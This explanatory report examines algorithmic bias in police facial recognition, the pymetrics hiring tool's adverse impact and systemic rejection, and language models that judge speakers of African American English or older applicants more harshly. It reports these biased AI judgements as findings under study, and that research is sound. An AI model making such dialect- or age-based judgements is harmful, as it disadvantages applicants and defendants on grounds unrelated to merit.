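A finding of "no significant variation" does not rule out a disparity. When the current software was tested at a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to assess as statistically significant. A test with more people might have found them significant. The choice of threshold will also matter for the new algorithm. According to the Home Office's summary, police can consider changing it nationally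 as a matter of "operational policy". They used the same discretion in 2024 to restore the lower threshold.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use during 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, described the algorithm as "without bias" and said forces could begin rolling it out the following year. "Without bias" is a stronger claim than the Home Office made in its own summary of the test.

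The same announcement set out plans for an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice and a requirement for independent bias tests of law-enforcement technology. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The government still has to turn these plans into law. Meanwhile, the data regulator's audits have found mixed compliance with existing data protection rules, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police paused its live cameras on its own initiative after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

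The Home Office had test results as early as 2022, so a duty to test would not by itself have prevented the delay over the national database. The November announcement doesn't mention a duty to publish test results. William Webster, the current biometrics commissioner, had said after the bias became public that meaningful oversight requires "the timely publication of relevant research".

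## One hiring vendor and four million applications

The public waited more than a year for the results of the British face-search test. The hiring vendor pymetrics was more open. It gave outside researchers its records of 4,197,168 job applications and could ask them to remove confidential information, but it could not block unfavorable findings. About 3.4 million people had submitted the applications between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and pymetrics had scored every application. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings.

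pymetrics had taken precautions. It tested each model for racial bias before launch, and its own researchers had published an analysis that found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules.

### How pymetrics scored and checked

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model turned the results into a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. It did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers made the final decision, but a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so they had little time for applicants pymetrics had not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, although they couldn't see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

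To build a model, pymetrics asked at least 50 current employees in the role to play the games. It used these employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The label therefore recorded whether someone already had the job, and the model scored applicants by how closely their play resembled that of current staff. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that employers were supposed to pick their high performers. But employers could pick only from people they had already hired, so past hiring decisions still shaped the label.

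The models did not use race as an input, but gameplay can still act as a proxy for it. In one client's data, Wilson and colleagues compared each gameplay feature between pairs of racial groups and found significant differences in 17.5% or 33.4% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test.

Before launch, pymetrics ran each new model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had given their race and sex, with each group equally represented. If any group's pass rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, staff tried other combinations of gameplay features. If no version passed, they didn't launch the model. In summer 2020, Wilson and colleagues fed in manipulated employee data to try to get a biased model past these checks, but failed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors'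 university, and four of its employees are co-authors of the article.

The auditors' one doubt was that the bias group, which consisted of people who had applied for other jobs, might play differently from the applicants for a particular job. Suppose a model favours quick reactions, and 60% of each racial group in the bias group pass. If the Black applicants for one job are older than the White ones, 42% of the Black applicants might pass compared with 60% of the White ones, giving an impact ratio of 42 ÷ 60 = 0.7. pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants after launch and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those retests.

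### What the pooled figures hid

Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications. pymetrics had recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. This agreed with the company's analysis. But the US guidelines concern the adverse impact of an employer's procedure for a given job, so the researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

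| Applicants | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions where the system discriminated against them, and 30.7% of Black applicants, or 36,921 people, applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, incorrectly gives the 26% as a share of applicants.

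The summary uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain how an average can hide a disparity. With invented numbers, the example might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Both jobs | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

The impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, well below the threshold. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the tool slightly favours Black applicants, and would pass it, because 52 ÷ 62 is 0.84. The pooled rates hide the problem partly because the warehouse model favours Black applicants. But most Black applicants applied to the warehouse, where the model recommends a larger share of both races than the finance model does, and that alone would be enough to hide the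 problem. If the warehouse model recommended 70% of White applicants too, the pooled rates would be 62% for Black applicants and 54% for White applicants.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that opposite biases of this sort were "roughly the pattern we found" (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). The published figures show how large the gaps were, but not how much they cancelled out. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Closing that gap would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, so these positions could account for the whole pooled gap with White applicants. The pooled gap looked modest because about three-quarters of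 Black applicants' applications went to other positions.

The researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University (2026). The models may have learned traits that were common among employees hired through a biased process. The researchers could not check whether the gaps were larger where the employees used as examples were mostly White, because they did not have data on those employees' race. Another possible cause is that the bias group was a poor match for the real applicants, as the auditors feared.

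Stanford HAI's summary goes further than the evidence when it says that these tools "increase racial bias", because the study has no figures for how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues mention that an experiment by Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. But that experiment varied the name on randomly generated applications, whereas the pymetrics figures compare real people who may have played the games differently.

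Many of the applicants were outside the United States. The most common city in the data is London, and more than half of the applicants have no recorded country. For positions outside the United States, the four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark, not a legal standard.

### How large a gap one position can reveal

Testing each position separately leaves fewer people in each comparison, so chance has more influence. The researchers measured significance with this formula:

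z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The square root gives the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

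If a position with 2,404 applications has the same mix as the whole dataset, about 87 applicants say they are Black and 341 say they are White. With a pooled recommendation rate (p) of 57%, the standard error of the gap between the two groups' rates is about 0.059, so the gap must be at least 1.96 × 0.059, or about 12 percentage points, to be statistically significant. The four-fifths rule sets almost the same limit. If the model recommends 58.3% of White applicants, it must recommend at least 46.6% of Black applicants to pass, a difference of about 12 points. At a position of this size, a real gap of 12 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

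Among 772 positions, some will show a large gap by luck, so the researchers also corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduced this to 82 by requiring stronger evidence, so that only about 5% of the flagged positions are likely to be false alarms. For the position with 87 Black applicants, it raises the gap needed to flag it to roughly 17 points. Some of the 54 positions removed by the correction may therefore have had a real problem, and a regulator investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test.

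The method could exaggerate the problem because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and a small group may do best by luck. But this affects every group, and the method flagged only four positions for White applicants and six for Hispanic applicants. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain more than a few of the 82 flagged positions.

The positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants received an average of nearly 490 applications from them, more than five times as many as the position in the example. Adverse impact is easier to confirm where more people apply, so the study provides much less evidence about positions with fewer applicants. The researchers could not test the other 974 positions for bias against Black applicants.

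Missing data made this worse, because 60% of applicants had no recorded race. pymetrics had told its auditors that over 75% of players completed its survey, but employers could decide whether applicants were asked their race. With complete data, the example position would have about 217 Black and 850 White applicants, and a gap of about 7 points would be statistically significant. The researchers expect that complete data would show more people were affected. The percentage of positions with adverse impact could rise or fall, since people who withhold their race may have different results from those who give it.

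Even complete data from one position would not reveal a gap as small as the one among human recruiters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 23%, an auditor needs about 7,150 people in each group. A position of typical size has 217 Black applicants, so the auditor would need data from about 33 such positions.

An auditor therefore has good reason to combine positions, as New York City's audit law allows vendors to do, but should calculate the gap within each position and average the gaps rather than add up the raw totals. This removes the effect of which jobs people applied for, though opposite biases can still cancel out. To check for this, the auditor can also estimate how much more the gaps vary between positions than chance would produce, as Kline and colleagues did for employers.

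Smaller groups need separate tests too. Among Black women, 43.8% of applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because dividing applicants by both race and sex creates more groups, which makes it more likely that one will have an unusually high rate by chance. pymetrics had not checked such combinations before launch, and the 2020 audit excluded them by prior agreement.

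### Rejected from every position

Each applicant had one identity number, so Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people from employer to employer. They suspected that when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms (algorithmic monoculture), some people are turned down for every position they apply for (systemic rejection).

About 10% of people who applied for four positions were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten were rejected from all ten. The second figure is striking, but it represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants made exactly ten applications. The first figure represents roughly 3,600 people. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one position that used pymetrics.

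Some people will be rejected everywhere even if employers decide independently, so the researchers calculated how many to expect. If every position rejects 41.8% of applicants and the decisions are unrelated, the chance of four rejections is

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 3%

For ten applications it is about 0.02%. The researchers' baseline is more precise because it uses the actual rejection rate of each position a person applied for. Observed systemic rejection was above this baseline for every number of applications.

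Several features of pymetrics' system could produce this result. Different employers sometimes used the same model, which gave an applicant the same score at each. The researchers found 42 such models, though few people applied to two employers that shared one. A more common cause is probably that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and used them for every application in that time, so playing badly once could hurt all of those applications.

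But decisions can also agree because applicants differ. Imagine that half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and that unrelated employers reject the strong ones 20% of the time and the weak ones 64% of the time. The average rejection rate is 42%, much like pymetrics' rate. The share rejected from four positions is

(0.20⁴ + 0.64⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 8.5%

which is almost three times the 3% expected from independence, with no shared vendor involved. To blame the vendor for the excess, one needs to know how often the same people would have been rejected everywhere by separate decision-makers.

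The researchers tried to find out by applying their method to data from Kline and colleagues, who sent applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, systemic rejection closely matched the independence baseline. For example, the baseline for four applications was 33.3%, and the observed rate was 28.9%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single provider.

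This comparison is weaker than it looks. The applicants in the earlier experiment were fictitious, and the experimenters made their applications about equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues created "applicants" by grouping applications that shared a name and certain other details. These applicants had few consistent differences for employers to agree on, so employers' decisions would look nearly independent even if employers usually agree about real people. It would be fairer to compare how several unrelated vendors or recruiters judge the same real applicants.

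The comparison also shows that excess systemic rejection differs from total systemic rejection. With four applications, the fictitious applicants were nearly three times as likely as pymetrics' applicants to be rejected everywhere, because the companies contacted only about a quarter of them. But contact from an employer is worth more than a recommendation from pymetrics, which only keeps an application under consideration.

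To test whether people rejected everywhere they applied would have done better by applying more widely, the researchers sampled 1,000 applicants and asked pymetrics to run their stored game results through 495 of its models. They obtained results for 939 people. Even the least successful was recommended by 52 models, so pymetrics had not shut any of them out completely.

But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers identified the models that might plausibly have assessed each person, based on where other applicants to the same positions had also applied. They then drew models at random from this narrower set. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The exact figure of 25 is uncertain because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, so the result depends heavily on the few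 who did worst.

### Whether monoculture costs anyone a job

More frequent rejections do not necessarily mean that more people end up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates, and both use an algorithm that ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carl third. The first firm hires Ana. The second then hires Ben, even though the same algorithm led the first firm to reject him. If the firms used different algorithms, one of the three would still be without a job.

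Sharing an algorithm also doesn't necessarily increase any one person's risk. If all rankings are equally likely, Carl misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings. With separate algorithms, he misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. His chance of missing out is one-third in both cases.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that the effect on groups depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm may shut out one group, while a mixture of algorithms leaves everyone some chance. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture could do so by accident.

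This is a good reply to anyone who infers higher unemployment from the pymetrics figures, but it is less convincing as a reply to the worry that the same people are rejected again and again. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs each year. If the rankings are random and change every year, a person has a one in 1,000 chance of missing out three years running. If the ranking is fixed, total unemployment is the same, but the same ten people miss out every year. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking long unemployment to worse health, depleted savings and fewer interviews. They have no data on whether the people pymetrics rejected everywhere stayed out of work or found jobs elsewhere.

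Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection to monoculture. Several separate algorithms contain more information about candidates than one equally good algorithm does, and they are more likely to give unfamiliar types of candidate a chance. An employer could get the same benefit by combining the algorithms into one, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

### Language models that agree with one another

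The pymetrics records end in 2022, and employers now increasingly use language models to screen applicants. Even if employers choose different models, those models may make similar decisions, because developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested this with two versions of each of ten models from different developers. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been post-trained, which means trained further towards wanted behaviour.

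Each test gave a model a vacancy and two short applicant profiles and asked which applicant to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a Black or White man or woman, either under 35 or over 45. They covered 76 occupations and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the profiles half the time. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

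Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, mostly because the models agreed more about qualifications. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 9.3% of the variation in the pretrained models' choices and 16.5% after post-training, while the share explained by race, sex and age barely changed. An employer would probably regard this shift toward qualifications as an improvement.

The measure of exclusion also makes agreement look worse than it is. Because one of the two applicants has to lose, models that always agreed on the better candidate would exclude about half of the applicants, however fair and accurate they were. Models that chose at random would exclude about 1%. Losing one vacancy to a stronger rival is very different from being unable to find work. The figure also depends heavily on the format of the question. When the researchers asked the models to rate a single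 applicant from 1 to 10, exclusion rates rose from under 1% before post-training to between 47% and 55% after it.

The difference between age groups is more worrying. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues' results show that post-training widened an existing gap, though they call the age bias new. The pretrained models were already about 2 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and post-training added another 3.6 points. The bias grew in eight of the ten models. The researchers could test intermediate versions of only one model family, AllenAI's Olmo. Its penalty for older applicants rose from about 5 points to about 10 when AllenAI trained the model on examples of good answers.

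Gao and colleagues suspected that post-training had reversed the bias against Black names, but they had tested only finished models. The new study compared models before and after post-training, and found that it raised the selection rate for Black applicants by 1.5 points relative to White ones. Nearly all of this came from two models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4, which had favoured White applicants by about 7 points before post-training and showed almost no gap afterwards. Post-training can therefore remove a racial bias, but it made little difference to racial bias in most of these models. Granite 4 also acquired a 10-point bias against older applicants during post-training, which an audit of race alone would have missed.

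The results show that using ten different suppliers doesn't guarantee ten independent opinions. They don't show how often employers' actual systems exclude older people, because the models tested were all fairly small ones that run on a single processor, and the profiles were much shorter than real résumés.

### Whether algorithms are easier to audit than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that it can be easier to prove discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. A manager who turned someone down may lie about the reason or not know it. The paper accepts that reading an algorithm's code often won't reveal the reason either, but an investigator can run the algorithm on any case and see the result.

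An investigator can also examine how people built the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the procedure that trains it. In training, people choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the past cases used as examples. With records of those decisions, an investigator can change one, retrain the algorithm and see whether a gap disappears. The experiment that replaced cost with illness as the outcome predicted by the US health-care score worked this way.

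The argument holds only if organisations store the data and let investigators use it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

The pymetrics study supports both the argument and the condition. Running 939 people through 495 models produced 464,805 decisions, and running them again would give the same answers. No one could ask human recruiters to make that many decisions and repeat them exactly. The vendor's records also let researchers follow people between employers. A single employer could have checked its own positions for adverse impact, but it could not have known that an applicant was being rejected everywhere else.

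The researchers could use the scores to measure the gaps but not to explain them. They couldn't see how pymetrics had developed each model, so they don't know whether a fairer version would have served the employer equally well. They also couldn't run a paired test, because the inputs included no name or race to change. And they had no measure of job performance. Adverse impact can be established without one, but an employer defending its selection method would want to show that people with higher scores do the job better.

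Outsiders would have learned very little without the vendor's cooperation. Kline and colleagues could test human recruiters by sending them invented applications, but it would be far harder to invent thousands of people who play psychological games convincingly. A game-based system with a secretive owner may therefore be harder to audit than a human recruiter.

Having the data doesn't expose bias unless someone does the right calculation. pymetrics held the scores throughout, and the calculation that revealed the gaps is simple. It is unclear whether the company's retests missed the gaps, or found them and led it to replace some of the models. The first public account of adverse impact by position came in May 2026, more than three years after the last application in the data. By then, 36,921 Black and 105,118 Asian applicants had applied for at least one of the affected positions. Another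 company bought pymetrics in August 2022, so the results may not describe the current product.

Other vendors have little incentive to follow its example. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage companies from sharing data or asking applicants about race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access to data, as the European Union has done for very large online platforms.

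## What language models learn from dialect and stereotypes in text

Each pymetrics model learned from the game results of a few dozen employees, whereas a language model learns many of its associations in pretraining, from billions of sentences that people wrote for other purposes.

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that after "the nurse said that", the next word in the training text is "she" 80 times out of 100 and "he" 20 times. If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, its average penalty is

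−[0.8 × log p + 0.2 × log(1 − p)]

If p is the probability the model gives to the more common word, the average loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.50, when p = 0.8, so training pushes the model towards the 80:20 split in the text without anyone writing a rule about nurses. The model also uses the same weights for every sentence, so an association can carry over to sentences it has never seen. If pages that mock the way a group speaks are full of insults, those insults can become more probable after any text written in a similar way.

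In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan drew wide attention to the idea that AI systems learn stereotypes from text. They tested word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Their tests imitated the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. In embeddings made from web text, names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Several other studies have found human-like associations in ordinary text, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

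Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders can seldom compare it with what the model writes. OLMo 7B is an exception because it is fully open. For *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues counted gendered words near 220 job titles in samples of its training text. Only 28 of the jobs appeared more often with words for women than for men, and women were rarer in the text than in the real workforce. The pretrained model's output followed the same pattern but mentioned women slightly less often than the training text did. Post-trained versions mentioned women more often, but the researchers prompted them with questions instead of unfinished sentences, which may explain part of the change.

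### The same sentence in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used the dialect to test language models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. In one tweet about bad dreams, "they be feelin too real" becomes "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the models gave to various adjectives as the next word.

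For each adjective, they divided its probability after the African American English version by its probability after the standard version. They then took the logarithm and averaged over all the pairs:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log[P(x | aᵢ) ÷ P(x | sᵢ)]

Here x is the adjective, aᵢ and sᵢ are the two versions of tweet i, and n is the number of pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version and 0.1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the adjective is more strongly associated with African American English, and zero means dialect makes no difference on average. Because real people differ in what they say as well as how they say it, the researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

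They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the first three models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". American students had the same three words in their top five for Black people in surveys published in 1933 and 1951.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any ever recorded experimentally in people. But the surveys asked people openly about African Americans, while the models were given tweets that signaled race only through dialect. People who would never tick "lazy" on a form might still think less of someone who wrote one of these tweets. Showing people the same tweets would allow a fairer comparison.

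The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical job title was only about 4 or 5% less probable after African American English. But psychologist, professor and economist had some of the weakest links to the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. The strength of a job's link to the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in prestige.

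In a third experiment, the models judged imaginary defendants, with one tweet as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime. The researchers counted whichever verdict was more probable after adjusting for the model's general leaning toward one verdict, so a tiny shift in probability could change the result. The experiment shows that dialect affects the models' choices when they have no other information, but not how much it would matter in a case with real evidence.

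One alternative explanation is that language models rate any non-standard writing poorly. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with added errors, and found that this explanation could not adequately account for the results. It may still be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) used a similar association test and found that models also link some German dialects with negative traits.

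The dialect test doesn't require access to a model's weights or training text, and researchers could have run it on GPT-2 in 2019. By the time this study appeared in August 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using language models. Secrecy limited the study mainly with GPT-4. OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities of all the words, so the researchers had to leave that model out of some analyses.

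### Why training removed the open prejudice but not the other kind

When Hofmann and colleagues asked the same models about Black people directly, the answers were much more favorable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all the top adjectives were positive, such as "brilliant". A model can therefore show little bias when a prompt names a group (stated bias) but strong bias when the prompt only hints at the group through dialect or a name (implicit bias).

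To see what training on human feedback had done, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training. They rated each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| How the prompt indicated race | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named it | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Used dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large, but the second could be due to chance. The article's discussion says that models trained with human feedback have stronger implicit prejudice, but its test found no significant increase. The two models also differed in more than human feedback, since OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3.5 on newer data. The firmer conclusion is that whatever improved the direct answers left the dialect effect about the same.

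Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers are removing the racism they know about. Developers filter slurs out of the training text and reward polite answers about named groups, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English alike.

Filtering may make matters worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that automatic quality filters disproportionately remove African American writing, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training sets. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. According to Haq and Saldías, these models often give lower scores to text in the dialect and are about 4% less accurate on it.

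*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested gave standard English continuations a higher probability, even after text in African American English. The scarcity of the dialect in training data may explain this. The models treat standard English as the default, though this isn't prejudice in itself. Results were more mixed when the models had to choose between two continuations. After text in the dialect, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked African American English 63.4% of the time.

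### Newer models

The dialect effect persists in models newer than those in the 2024 study. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts, each in both dialects with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the writer seemed educated.

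| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers when the text was in African American English | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

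The first row is the least surprising, because "professional tone" may partly mean "written in standard English". The gaps for intelligence and self-discipline are harder to explain without bias. The size of these gaps is uncertain, however, because most rest on only 15 pairs of texts. Törnberg also built the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features. Hofmann and colleagues found that using more such features in a text strengthens the associations, so his texts may exaggerate the effect of dialect in ordinary writing.

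Real tweets produced smaller effects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 pairs from the 2024 study and had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Tweets in standard English got better ratings on nearly every trait, but most differences were small to moderate.

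The gap widened when a model saw both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. A test that scores one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of tools that rank people against each other. Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both versions the score it had given the standard one. When the model rated tweets separately, this training narrowed the gap for about half the traits but widened it for others, including intelligence.

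Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialect often made the bias worse, which they say contradicts the earlier finding that models respond more favourably when race is explicit. But the two experiments tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and showed no tweet, whereas the later study added a label to a tweet written in the dialect. A model could describe Black people very favourably and still give a lower rating to a text labelled as African American English.

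### Younger women online than at work

The cost records behind the US health-care score were accurate but measured illness poorly. Online images and text can themselves misrepresent the population. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age because stereotypes about it, unlike most others, can be checked against a census. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

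The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, covering 3,495 social categories such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Women looked younger than men in every collection. For celebrities, whose real ages are known, the gap was 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. The film industry does employ younger women, so the celebrity pictures aren't false, but they give a misleading impression of women in general. So do the Google results for ordinary occupations. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but men looked older in the images.

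Text showed the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (correlation 0.87). Eight other language models gave similar results.

To see whether a chatbot passes this on, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. They used 54 occupations and 32 names, half of them female, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience.

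ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. The effects were small. Each additional year of age added about 0.04 points, so an age gap of 1.6 years would change a score by less than a tenth of a point. ChatGPT had also written a different résumé for each name, so the scores don't compare identical résumés under different names. The gap in invented experience is the more practical concern, since a woman who asks a chatbot for a first draft may get one that understates her experience.

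People also absorb the pattern. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants searched for pictures of occupations and then guessed the average age of people in them. Those who picked a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years younger than those who picked a man for the same occupation. If people repeat guesses like these online, future models will learn from them, though the study didn't test that.

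### How picking the likeliest word exaggerates a pattern

The penalty in pretraining teaches a model to match the proportions in its training text. Its output also depends on how the software picks words from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% at some point in a story about an engineer. If the software draws at random in those proportions, about 60 stories in 100 will have a male engineer, but if it always picks the more likely word, all 100 will.

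Most systems have a setting between these two extremes, called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the example becomes

0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%

and as T approaches zero the share of men approaches 100%.

In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of exaggeration in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in the words of a text in varying order instead of from left to right. At each step, its default method keeps the proposed words with the highest probabilities, so it tends to discard an unlikely pronoun and draw again. The researchers compared the model's initial probability of a female main character with how often one appeared in the stories it wrote about 60 occupations. On a log-odds scale, the relationship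 had a slope of 1.80, where a slope of 1 would mean no exaggeration. At 1.80, an 80:20 split becomes about 92:8.

LLaDA's default method also pushed the stories towards men. The model initially gave a 66% probability to a female manager, but only 21% of its stories about managers had one. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because the slope stayed above 1.4 at every setting tested. Choosing the character's gender first, at random from the model's own probabilities, removed almost all of the distortion.

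Ordinary language models write from left to right, and sampling from them at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely words reproduces their probabilities exactly. When Che and colleagues made one such model, Qwen2.5-7B, always pick the most likely word, the overall share of female characters rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%. However, an average over many occupations can hide larger changes within individual occupations. Suppose a model writes 90% women for eight jobs and 30% women for two others, or 78% overall. If it always picks the more likely option, the overall figure rises only to 80%, but every character in the first eight jobs is now a woman and every character in the other two is a man.

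Training can also amplify bias, as *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) found in earlier models trained on text and images with a gender imbalance. Random drawing can't correct that amplification. It also isn't a sensible remedy for decisions about people, because it would still reproduce the bias, even if in the right proportions, and a court or an employer needs decisions that don't depend on dialect at all.

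### Preferences behind a refusal

Many models refuse to answer when someone asks which group is most likely to commit a crime, and fairness tests often count a refusal as a good result. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked what the models would have answered if they had not refused.

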